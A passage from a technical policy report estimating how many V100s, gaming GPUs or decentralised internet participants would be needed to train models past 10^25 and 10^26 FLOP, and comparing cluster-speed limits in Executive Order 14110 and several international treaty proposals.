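| MegaScale, while running | 172 | 16.1 million | 6,720 | 67,200 | 672,000 |

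Such an inspector could ignore 10^27 FLOP, since GPT-4's cluster would need about 12 years to reach it at its reported speed. The cluster would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 44 days.

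## GPT-3 and the V100: could a V100 fleet reach 10^26 FLOP?

The V100, the A100's predecessor, runs at 125 TFLOP/s in FP16, two fifths of the A100's 16-bit speed, and does not support BF16. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020 and later told outside researchers how fast the chips had run. At that speed, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 470,000 V100s, compared with about 109,000 A100s at the speed they reached in training GPT-4. The largest V100 machine on record had 27,648 of the chips.

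### GPT-3 at 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give GPT-3's training compute as 3.14×10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. They calculated it as 6 operations per parameter per token, for 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

The speed comes from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a paper written mostly by Google researchers. They put the run at 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s:

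1. At 24.6 TFLOP/s each, 10,000 chips perform 2.46×10^17 FLOP/s.
2. Dividing 3.14×10^23 by that gives 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days.
3. The run therefore took about 3.5 million chip-hours, at 20% of the V100's peak.

OpenAI supplied the speed, the power use and the total FLOP. Patterson and colleagues inferred the 10,000 chips from an Nvidia press release and used that number to calculate the 14.8 days, so the duration is an estimate. They note that the energy use would be the same if 1,000 chips had run for 20 weeks. The chip-hours would also be the same, so the guess about cluster size does not affect the counts below.

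In 100 days, one V100 at this speed performs 2.13×10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 47,000 chips, and 10^26 takes 470,000. If the 24.6 TFLOP/s excludes stoppages and the run lost a tenth of its time to them, 10^26 takes about 520,000. An H100 at Llama's speed does the work of 14 of these V100s, although its peak speed is only eight times as high.

*Carbontracker* (2020) divided GPT-3's total training compute by 130 TFLOP/s, the peak speed of the fastest V100 model, and got 27,956 GPU-days. At the measured speed, the run took about 148,000 GPU-days, more than five times as many.

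### Has later software reached 35%?

At 35% utilisation, a V100 achieves 44 TFLOP/s, and the count for 10^26 FLOP falls to about 265,000. A utilisation of 20% was probably low even for 2020. Patterson and colleagues also list four language models that Google trained at 34 to 48 TFLOP/s per chip on its TPU v3, which has nearly the same peak as the V100.

V100s have since done better in tests. *ZeRO* (2019) describes software that divides the training state among the chips instead of duplicating it. The software reached 15 PFLOP/s on 400 V100s, or 30% of peak. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) reports 25 PFLOP/s on 512 V100s with a later version, which is 40% of peak and 49 TFLOP/s per chip. At that speed, 236,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

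So software has passed 35% on V100s, but two things make the result hard to carry over to a large run. One is recomputation. Rajbhandari and colleagues write that developers trained GPT-3 and similar models with recomputed activations, which adds a third to the arithmetic. They don't make clear whether their 49 TFLOP/s includes the repeated work. If it does, the useful speed is about 37 TFLOP/s, or 29% of peak, and 10^26 FLOP takes 315,000 chips. (OpenAI's figure has the same ambiguity. If its 24.6 TFLOP/s includes recomputation, the useful speed was 18.5, and the count for 10^26 rises to about 630,000.)

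The other is the length of each training step. ZeRO-Infinity spreads the weights over all the chips and sends each layer's weights to a chip shortly before it needs them. These transfers slow training only a little if the chip then computes for a long time. In the test with a trillion-parameter model, each chip processed about five 1,024-token sequences per step, which takes at least ten minutes at 49 TFLOP/s.

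A 10^26 run could not take such long steps. A model of that size needs 16.7 trillion tokens, so at Llama's 16 million tokens per step, the run would have about a million steps of eight seconds each. Keeping the ten-minute steps on 236,000 chips would require batches of 1.2 billion tokens. Batches that large would make training less effective, so 40% on 512 chips is weak evidence for a fleet hundreds of times larger. A safer guess seems to be 20 to 30%.

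### Summit

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran Summit, the largest known V100 machine. According to Pilz and colleagues, it had the most chips of any leading AI supercomputer in January 2019. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a company could have owned a larger V100 fleet that they missed.

Summit's 27,648 chips had a combined peak of 3.456×10^18 FLOP/s, and WikiChip gives the same figure. Pilz and colleagues give 3.5×10^19 in a footnote, which must be a mistake, since they also say that Colossus, at 2.0×10^20, was over 50 times as fast. The table shows how long the whole machine would have needed.

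| Speed per V100 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's, 24.6 TFLOP/s | 170 days | 4.7 years |
| 35% of peak, 44 TFLOP/s | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| ZeRO-Infinity's, 49 TFLOP/s | 85 days | 2.3 years |
| Peak, 125 TFLOP/s | 33 days | 335 days |

Summit, which had six V100s per node, provided over 200 million node-hours to researchers in almost six years, according to ORNL's *Users of Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gather for 20th annual meeting*. That is about 1.2 billion chip-hours. A 10^26 FLOP training run at GPT-3's speed per chip would take 1.13 billion chip-hours, nearly as many as Summit provided to all projects in its lifetime.

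Language-model developers did use Summit, on a much smaller scale. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained there on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 4×10^22 FLOP. The run used 3,072 GPUs, a ninth of the machine. Other projects were using the rest, and the slow network limited how many servers one run could use. The developers also found that they could not add more chips without enlarging the batch, already 4 million tokens, and that a larger batch would have hurt training. A bigger model gives each chip more to do per token, so it could have used more of the machine.

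They also had to rebuild PyTorch, the standard training software, because current versions weren't available prebuilt for Summit's IBM processors. Anyone assembling a fleet of old chips would likely have to do some similar work.

The laboratory planned to run Summit for five years, added a sixth (OLCF, *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement*, 2024), and retired it in November 2024.

### Memory, number format and links

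The V100 came with 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100. *ProtTrans* (2020) gives 16 for Summit's V100s. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 20 bytes of training state per parameter, more than the 12 in Meta's Llama run, because they include the 16-bit copies of the weights and gradients and a 32-bit copy of the gradients. At 20 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's training state takes 3.5 terabytes, which would fill 110 V100s with 32 gigabytes each or 219 with 16.

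For a model with a trillion parameters, they put the minimum at 800 V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 320 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. If the 16 chips in a server share each layer, those 800 V100s form a line of 50 servers. By Meta's formula for idle time, a developer would have to send 490 small batches down the line in each step to keep the idle share at 10%. With 470,000 chips and Llama's batch size, each copy of the model would get only three or four passages of 8,192 tokens per step, so most of the line would be idle.

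ZeRO-Infinity can get around the memory limit by moving the training state to the server's main memory and disks. Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to train models of up to a trillion parameters on a single server with 16 V100s. Speed stayed above 40 TFLOP/s per chip for models of up to 100 billion parameters. This solves the storage problem for a small group of chips with no deadline, but a 100-day run also has to complete its steps quickly.

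The lack of BF16 is more of a nuisance. FP16 keeps more digits than BF16 but covers a much narrower range, so very small gradients round to zero. Developers get around this by multiplying the model's error by a large factor before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same factor afterwards. *RedPajama* had to do this and also lower the learning rate, the size of each correction to the weights. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Meta's first Llama model of the same size on a broad set of tests. The paper suggests FP16 was partly responsible, but the training text also differed, so it is hard to say how much FP16 contributed. GPT-3 shows that a developer can train a large model without BF16.

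*Megatron-LM* (2019) describes servers of 16 V100s with 300 gigabytes a second of bandwidth between the chips inside and 100 between servers, or about 6 per chip. An H100 usually gets 50, but it also does eight times as much arithmetic at peak, so the two have about the same network bandwidth relative to their speed. Summit's servers had only 23 gigabytes a second for six V100s, according to *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025). That is under 4 per chip, or about 60% of the H100's bandwidth relative to speed. The number of servers the traffic has to cross is a bigger handicap than the bandwidth.

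### Power

At 300 watts each, 470,000 V100s draw about 140 MW for the chips alone. The same run on 33,800 H100s at Llama's speed draws 24 MW.

The full load is less certain. The general formula for site power gives about 290 MW, which is probably too high for V100s. For GPT-3, OpenAI measured 330 watts per chip, including the rest of the server, and a PUE of 1.10, which together give about 170 MW. Data Center Dynamics' *ORNL shreds 32,000 disk drives from Summit supercomputer* reports that Summit drew 13 MW, so 17 machines like it would draw about 220 MW.

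Today's largest sites could supply either amount of power, since Colossus needs 300 MW. Based on OpenAI's measurements, the V100 run would use about 410 gigawatt-hours over 100 days, which would cost $32 million at the $0.078 per kilowatt-hour that Patel and Nishball use. Electricity for the H100 run would cost about $9 million. A developer that could find 470,000 V100s could probably afford the extra electricity.

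### 10^25 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP is feasible on V100s. Summit could have done it in about half a year at GPT-3's speed per chip, if Oak Ridge had given the whole machine to one project and the network had handled the load. A cluster of 10,000 V100s would need 470 days at the same speed.

Finishing in 100 days would take more chips than any known V100 machine had, and failures add to the number. If V100s fail as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama run, a cluster of 47,000 would have a failure about once an hour. If each restart takes ten minutes, a developer would need about 58,000 chips to make up the lost time, and more if old V100s fail more often. A developer could build such a cluster with ordinary methods, but would have little reason to when 3,380 H100s do the same job.

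### 10^26 FLOP

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on V100s is not realistic. It would take as many V100s as 17 Summit supercomputers at the per-chip speed of GPT-3's training, and nearly ten Summits' worth at 35% utilisation. Pilz and colleagues find that V100s made up more than 90% of installed performance in their dataset between 2019 and 2021, so cloud companies may together have owned enough. But those chips were spread across many data centres, and a training run needs them on one fast network.

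At the Llama failure rate, a job on 470,000 chips would fail every six minutes, which is less time than a restart takes. It would make almost no progress without partial restarts like Meta's. If every failure stops the whole job for ten minutes, useful work per day is highest with between 150,000 and 300,000 chips. The fastest run at GPT-3's speed then takes between 430 and 630 days, depending on how evenly the failures are spaced.

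Training for longer helps less with V100s than with A100s. GPT-4's reported 25,000 A100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a year with better software, but GPT-3's 10,000 V100s would need almost 13 years. Summit would have needed 2.3 years even if each of its chips had matched the best per-chip speed measured on 512 chips.

| Basis | TFLOP/s per chip | Chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 in 100 days | Chips for 10^26 in 100 days | Chips for 10^27 in 100 days |
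|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as measured | 24.6 | 113 million | 47,000 | 470,000 | 4.7 million |
| *ZeRO*, 400 chips | 37.5 | 74 million | 30,900 | 309,000 | 3.1 million |
| 35% of peak | 44 | 63.5 million | 26,500 | 265,000 | 2.65 million |
| ZeRO-Infinity, 512 chips | 49 | 57 million | 23,600 | 236,000 | 2.4 million |

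## Gaming GPUs: could consumer cards reach 10^26 FLOP?

Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, the RTX 4090 of 2022 and the current RTX 5090, have the same kind of matrix units as its data-centre chips. On paper, an RTX 5090 has two thirds of an A100's BF16 throughput and more throughput than a V100. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 158,000 RTX 5090s at 35% utilisation and 552,000 at 10%. The best-documented training run on these gaming cards used 96 of them.

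### Which speed counts

NVIDIA's headline speed for the RTX 4090, 82.6 TFLOP/s, is for its shader cores, the general-purpose units that render game graphics. The matrix multiplications in training run on separate units called tensor cores, which reach 330.3 TFLOP/s in FP16, four times the shader figure.

But the 330.3 TFLOP/s figure applies only when the chip also keeps its running sums in FP16. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of small products, and FP16 has too few digits to add them accurately. In FP16, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so small contributions are lost once the sum is large. Developers therefore keep the sums in FP32, and the 4090 then runs at half the speed, 165.2 TFLOP/s, with either FP16 or BF16 inputs. According to *Puro-2B*, Nvidia imposes this limit artificially on the RTX 5090, whose tensor cores could otherwise run twice as fast.

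| Chip | BF16 (TFLOP/s) | FP8 (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 661 | 24 GB | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 419 | 32 GB | 575 W |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 700 W |

The older 4090 appears faster in FP8, but the two cards' FP8 figures are probably not comparable. The 4090 shares its FP8 design with the H100's generation, and DeepSeek found that those chips keep only about 14 bits of each running sum.

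The next table gives the number of cards for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

| Card and format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Cards at 35% | Cards at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, FP16 with FP16 sums | 330 | 100,000 | 350,000 |
| RTX 4090, BF16 with FP32 sums | 165 | 200,000 | 701,000 |
| RTX 5090, BF16 | 209.5 | 158,000 | 552,000 |
| RTX 5090, FP8 | 419 | 79,000 | 276,000 |

An estimate of 100,000 RTX 4090s therefore rests on a speed that developers could hardly use, and 200,000 is the better figure at 35%.

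### What 96 RTX 5090s achieved

The Puro-2B team, mostly at Tsinghua University, trained a language model with about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The team used 24 RTX 5090s for the first 439 billion tokens and 96 for the rest. The median speed was 238 TFLOP/s per card on the smaller cluster and 192 TFLOP/s on the larger one.

Both figures are close to or above the card's BF16 peak, because 72% of the arithmetic was in FP8. The team calculates a combined peak for this mixture:

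1 / (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5) = 327 TFLOP/s

The 24 cards ran at 73% of that and the 96 cards at 59%. The token counts are consistent with these speeds. By the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, the first phase took 6 × 2×10^9 × 439×10^9, or 5.3×10^21 FLOP. Spread over 24 cards and 10.4 days, that is about 243 TFLOP/s per card.

These utilisation figures are better than Meta's or DeepSeek's because the model is tiny. Each copy needed only two cards on the small cluster and four on the large one, so little data had to move between cards until they exchanged gradients at the end of each step. With the batch fixed at 6.3 million tokens, four times as many cards cut each step from about 13 seconds to 4. The speed per card fell by a fifth, mainly because each copy still had to exchange the same amount of gradient data in the shorter step.

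If every further fourfold increase cut throughput per card by another fifth, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would average about 59 TFLOP/s per card and need nearly 200,000 cards. This extrapolation is crude because a larger run would use larger batches, which raise throughput, and a much larger model, which lowers it a great deal on these cards.

### Why a large model would run slower

A 2-billion-parameter model is too small to be practical for a 10^26 FLOP training run, because it would have to process 8,300 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B did. A server with eight RTX 5090s has 256 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to train a model with about 21 billion parameters at 12 bytes each. Even that model would need nearly 800 trillion tokens, so a 10^26 FLOP run needs a model that spans many servers.

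Llama 3.1 405B's training state would fill 152 RTX 5090s or 203 RTX 4090s, compared with 61 H100s. Each of its 126 layers takes about 39 gigabytes, more than either gaming card holds, so the developer would have to split every layer between cards, which then exchange data several times per layer. The Puro-2B team avoided splitting layers because its cards' links were too slow. Software can move part of the training state to the server's main memory, but that traffic uses the same links. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory relative to their arithmetic, because inactive experts still take up memory.

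H100s exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, at 900 gigabytes a second in both directions combined. The gaming cards have no NVLink and use PCIe, the standard slot in a computer, which gives the RTX 5090 at most 128 gigabytes a second. The RTX 5090 therefore has a seventh of the H100's bandwidth and a fifth of its arithmetic speed, which might be tolerable. But Nvidia also disables direct transfers between gaming cards, so data must pass through main memory, and the measured two-way speed falls to 32 gigabytes a second.

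The Puro-2B team got around this with a modified driver, which Nvidia does not support. The driver raised two-way bandwidth from 32 to 111 gigabytes a second. A similar change to the traffic between servers raised the speed at which 24 cards could combine their gradients from 8.9 to 19.9 gigabytes a second. Even so, the eight cards in each server shared one 400-gigabit network connection, whereas an H100 usually has one to itself.

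Utilisation of 35% of BF16 peak is therefore doubtful for a large model on gaming cards, though nobody seems to have measured it. FP8 would recover part of the loss.

### Power, price and the driver licence

Eight RTX 5090s draw up to 4.6 kilowatts and eight H100s up to 5.6, but the H100s have nearly five times the peak speed. At 35% utilisation, a 10^26 run in BF16 would need very roughly 190 MW on either gaming card, compared with 50 MW on H100s by the same formula. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and a building full of cards designed for desktop cases would need cooling beyond what the cards provide.

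Gaming cards are attractive because of their price. *Puro-2B* puts the cost of an RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour, counting hardware and electricity over five years. At the speed of the 96-card cluster, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $45 million, compared with about $160 million for H100s at $2 an hour and Llama's speed. The gaming cards would stay cheaper as long as each ran at more than about 53 TFLOP/s. This comparison is biased in their favor, because the H100 rental price includes the owner's profit, while the $0.31 leaves out the network, which is a minor cost for 12 servers but a major one for 20,000.

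Nvidia's driver licence is also a legal obstacle. It allows users to run the GeForce driver, which these cards need, only on hardware they own, and forbids them to deploy it in data centres or offer commercial hosting with it. The Register (2018) reported on 3 January that Nvidia had added the data-centre clause within the previous few days, with an exception for blockchain processing. In Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*, Nvidia explained that it had not built the cards for data centres, though many customers suspected it of protecting sales of its more expensive chips. The licence also forbids users to bypass technical limitations in the software, which may cover some of the changes behind the Puro-2B speeds.

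The licence restricts the software rather than the card, so it constrains law-abiding companies without changing what the hardware can do. The Puro-2B paper found no widely available public rental of RTX 5090s and attributes this to the licence. A developer who wanted 158,000 of them would have to buy them.

### Training over the internet

Gaming cards are mostly in people's homes, so the other way to use them is to link them there over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second. If the computers exchanged full gradients after every step, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

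Developers get around this by communicating rarely and sending little. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such run so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a round of training went as follows:

1. Each participant starts from the same weights and trains alone for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes.
2. It calculates how far its weights have moved. From every block of 4,096 changes it selects the 64 largest and shrinks each to 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position.
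3. It stores what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so the information arrives late instead of being lost.
4. Everyone downloads the others' changes, averages them and begins the next round from the result.

Sending one value in 64 at 14 bits, instead of every value at 32 bits, cuts traffic by a factor of 146. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

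That figure is hard to reconcile with the assumed connection speeds of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Even after compression, one participant's changes are about 2 gigabytes. Downloading them from 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes, so the chips would compute for only two thirds of the time. Either the participants had much faster connections or the units are wrong. Downloads would take even longer for home users.

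| Model trained over the internet | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Multiple needed for 10^25 | Multiple needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0×10^22 | up to 112 H100s | 167 | 1,670 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | not given | 35 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | about 160 B200s | 21 | 210 |

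INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B ran on data-centre chips. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight B200s, which few individuals own, and at most 20 participants contributed to any one round. The two runs show that developers can train over slow links between servers, but they provide no evidence about gaming cards, because the chips within each server had fast connections and plenty of memory.

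If each Covenant-72B participant had exactly eight B200s, the run's batch sizes imply about 530 TFLOP/s per GPU during the computing phase and about 500 overall. At the overall speed, a 100-day run would need about 290 eight-GPU servers to reach 10^25 FLOP and 2,900 to reach 10^26.

The finished model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing, since each question has four choices. Operations performed over the internet count towards a legal threshold whether or not they produce a capable model.

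### How far could it scale?

Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of today's largest runs, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The compute used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, an internet run would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 10^26 around the start of 2028. It would still be far behind the frontier, but legal thresholds are fixed and do not rise with the frontier.

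Whether it continues depends on recruiting hardware. Epoch AI compares two earlier networks. Folding@home, the largest volunteer network on record, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 15,000 RTX 4090s in BF16. Running at that speed for 100 days would give 2×10^25 FLOP, and running at 35% of it would give only 7×10^24. The Bitcoin network is far larger. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI developer would need to offer a comparable reward.

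Epoch AI's estimate of current capacity looks too high. It puts the effective speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, at which training would have taken six days. The batch sizes imply about 8×10^16 FLOP/s with all 20 participants. Epoch's figure is probably a peak, since it matches the peak FP8 speed of the 24 or so participants active at a time. If so, the gap to the largest data centres is nearly 4,000-fold instead of 300-fold.

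Model quality also falls as more participants join. In experiments cited by Epoch AI, going from one group of chips to eight hurt quality about as much as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend holds up to 10,000 groups, matching ordinary training would take six times as many operations, so a model trained this way with 10^26 FLOP would be about as good as an ordinary one trained with 1.7×10^25 FLOP.

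The more promising approach for gaming cards is to split the model among participants, so that none has to hold all of it. The company Pluralis compresses the data that passes between layers by up to 100 times and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a volunteer network. This method suits larger models better, because widening a layer increases the computation faster than the amount of data sent.

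Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many separate machines. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 computers generated answers with a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model on those answers. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast answers can be generated, and an RTX 5090 compares better with an H200 on bandwidth (37%) than on BF16 speed (21%). Its small memory is still a problem, since 32 billion parameters at 8 bits each would fill the card.

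### The 2024 judgement

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommended that regulators not regulate consumer hardware, partly to protect privacy, and focus on data-centre chips, which made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022. But they warned that "no foundational facts rule out" training a model on many linked gaming GPUs. They expected some loss of performance, though perhaps not enough to deter a determined developer, and called massively decentralised training technically infeasible at the time.

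Results since then support the warning for small models. Puro-2B shows that a dedicated cluster of gaming cards can be fast and cheap, but its run took 1.7×10^22 FLOP, about 6,000 times less than 10^26. Covenant-72B has made part of the remark about decentralised training out of date, though it used 20 well-equipped participants rather than a mass of home computers. A 10^26 estimate depends on how fast gaming cards can train a model too large for a single server, and no one has published that speed. Until someone does, 10 to 35% of BF16 peak is a reasonable range for planning.

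| Basis | TFLOP/s per chip | Chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 in 100 days | Chips for 10^26 in 100 days | Chips for 10^27 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 10% of BF16 peak | 16.5 | 168 million | 70,100 | 701,000 | 7.0 million |
| RTX 4090, 35% of BF16 peak | 58 | 48 million | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2.0 million |
| RTX 5090, 10% of BF16 peak | 21 | 133 million | 55,200 | 552,000 | 5.5 million |
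| RTX 5090, 35% of BF16 peak | 73 | 37.9 million | 15,800 | 158,000 | 1.58 million |
| *Puro-2B*, 96 RTX 5090s, mostly FP8 | 192 | 14.5 million | 6,030 | 60,300 | 603,000 |

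## Limits on cluster speed: 10^20 operations per second, 16 H100s and other proposals

A limit on total FLOP is hard to check in time, because the total is only a plan before the run, and the model is already trained by the end. Chips are easier to check because an inspector can count them before training starts. President Biden's 2023 order on AI therefore covered large clusters as well as large runs, and several proposals for an international treaty also limit operations per second.

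Sastry and colleagues make the general case for governing hardware. A government can find chips, measure their computing power and keep them from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy code, data or a trained model. A few companies also dominate the key steps of chip production, so a government has few places to watch.

A speed limit can't stop a developer from reaching a given total, but it can make the run take so long that someone notices.

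### From speed to a yearly total

The conversion uses the hardware formula from the worked examples, with the number of chips and their peak speed combined into one figure, S, the peak speed of the whole cluster. A year has 3.15×10^7 seconds. At 35% utilisation, the cluster does as much useful work in a year as it would in 1.1×10^7 seconds at its peak:

**training compute in a year ≈ 1.1×10^7 × S**

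In a 100-day run, total compute is 3.0×10^6 times the cluster's speed in operations per second. A speed limit matches a limit on total compute for a run of about a year if the total is about ten million times the speed. A cluster at the speed limit would reach a total a million times its speed in about a month, and a total 100 million times its speed in nine years.

### The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110

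The order, as printed in the Federal Register, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed conditions, a cluster was large if it met all of the following:

- its machines stood together in a single data centre;
- networking of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them;
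- its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The number of H100s at the threshold depends on the number format:

1. In BF16, an H100 reaches 989×10^12 FLOP/s, so 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 101,000 chips.
2. In FP8, it reaches 1,979×10^12, so about 50,500 chips are enough.
3. At 35% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s performs 3.5×10^19 useful operations a second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 33 days.

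The 33-day estimate is realistic for the larger cluster, because Meta got 35% of BF16 peak from its H100s when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. To finish as quickly, the smaller cluster would have to reach 35% of its FP8 peak, twice what DeepSeek got from its chips. If its 50,500 H100s each ran at the speed Meta got, training would take 67 days.

xAI's Colossus shows how much the format could have mattered. It opened in September 2024, while the order was in force, with 100,000 H100s. In BF16 their combined peak is 9.89×10^19 FLOP/s, 1% below the threshold. In FP8 it is nearly twice the threshold. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the higher figure, but the order named no format.

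The threshold was high for its time. GPT-4's reported 25,000 A100s had a peak of 7.8×10^18 FLOP/s in BF16, about a thirteenth of the threshold. It also missed some clusters that could train a model above 10^26 FLOP. A cluster with a third as many chips as one at the threshold can do that in 100 days, and about 9,200 H100s can do it in a year. For those runs, the government would have relied on developers to report their training plans, which the order also required.

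The networking condition excluded training over the internet, where home connections are more than a thousand times slower than 100 gigabits a second. It would have covered any normal training cluster. Each A100 in ByteDance's cluster, for example, had a 200-gigabit link. The single-data-centre requirement left a bigger gap. Meta spread its test on 98,000 GPUs over several buildings, and a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring data centres could argue that neither reached 10^20 in BF16. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster more broadly, as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart.

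The state laws that kept the order's 10^26 figure after its revocation apply it to the model's total compute and set no cluster threshold.

### Speed limits in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them limit total training compute, and three of those four also limit speed: Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

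The table lists them alongside the 2023 order. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at the speed limit would take to reach the total, assuming 35% utilisation in the number format used to define its speed.

| Rule | Speed (FLOP/s) | H100s in BF16 | Total (FLOP) | Time to reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, reporting | 10^20 | 101,000 | 10^26 | 33 days |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^18 | 1,010 | 10^25 | 331 days |
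| Aguirre, cap | 10^20 | 101,000 | 10^27 | 331 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10^17 | 101 | 10^25 | 9 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, cap | 10^19 | 10,100 | 10^27 | 9 years |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 1.58×10^16 | 16 | 10^22 | 21 days |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 1.58×10^16 | 16 | 10^24 | 5.7 years |

**Aguirre.** Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to cap a model's total compute at 10^27 FLOP and its speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. The speed cap is meant to stop AI systems from operating too quickly, and it applies to running a model, not to training it. At 10^20 useful operations per second, a model with a trillion active parameters would write about 50 million tokens per second. A developer could train on a far larger cluster as long as the model's total compute stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

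The lower pair of numbers, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, does apply to hardware. Companies would report the compute of models above either one, and chips in any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. Aguirre also describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap cluster size in hardware.

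He says that a cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s would take several months to reach 10^25 FLOP. This is true at peak speed, where the run takes 116 days, but at 35% utilisation it takes 11 months.

Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was larger than the training compute of any model in March 2025, and he accepts that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a different number. If David Sacks is right that today's leading models are near 10^27, the cap would now stop developers at about their present scale. When a model learns from a larger model's outputs, Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, which the European Commission does not do.

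*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require licences above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit anything above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A single cluster at the speed cap performs about 1.1×10^26 FLOP in a year, so it would need nine years to come near the cap on total compute. Meta's Llama cluster, with a BF16 peak of 1.6×10^19 FLOP/s, would be illegal, while the model it trained would need only a licence.

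A mismatch in this direction may be useful, because a speed limit that makes a forbidden run last nine years gives inspectors a long time to find it. The plan aims to solve the problem of extinction risk for at least 20 years. The total limit is then a backstop against developers who combine several clusters.

**Scher and colleagues** at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much stricter limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to further train models that existed before the agreement.

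The agreement allows large clusters but requires their owners to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. An unmonitored cluster must not exceed the speed of 16 H100s or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to train one model across many small clusters. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are over the limit, as is one rack of 72 GB200s.

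Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, training in FP8 at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". In BF16 at 35% utilisation, the same chips would take 21 days and 5.7 years. Someone with unmonitored chips can therefore easily reach 10^22 FLOP. The researchers accept this because models of that size have so far been harmless. Reaching the banned total of 10^24 FLOP is impractical, though possible for a patient developer.

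They give several other reasons for the number 16:

- Few individuals own that many H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident.
- Finding every cluster gets harder as the limit falls. They expect inspectors to find 100,000 chips easily and 10,000 probably without much trouble, are unsure about 1,000, and think that anything below 100 may be quite difficult.
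- Small-scale training is probably safe if the agreement also bans research into better training methods.

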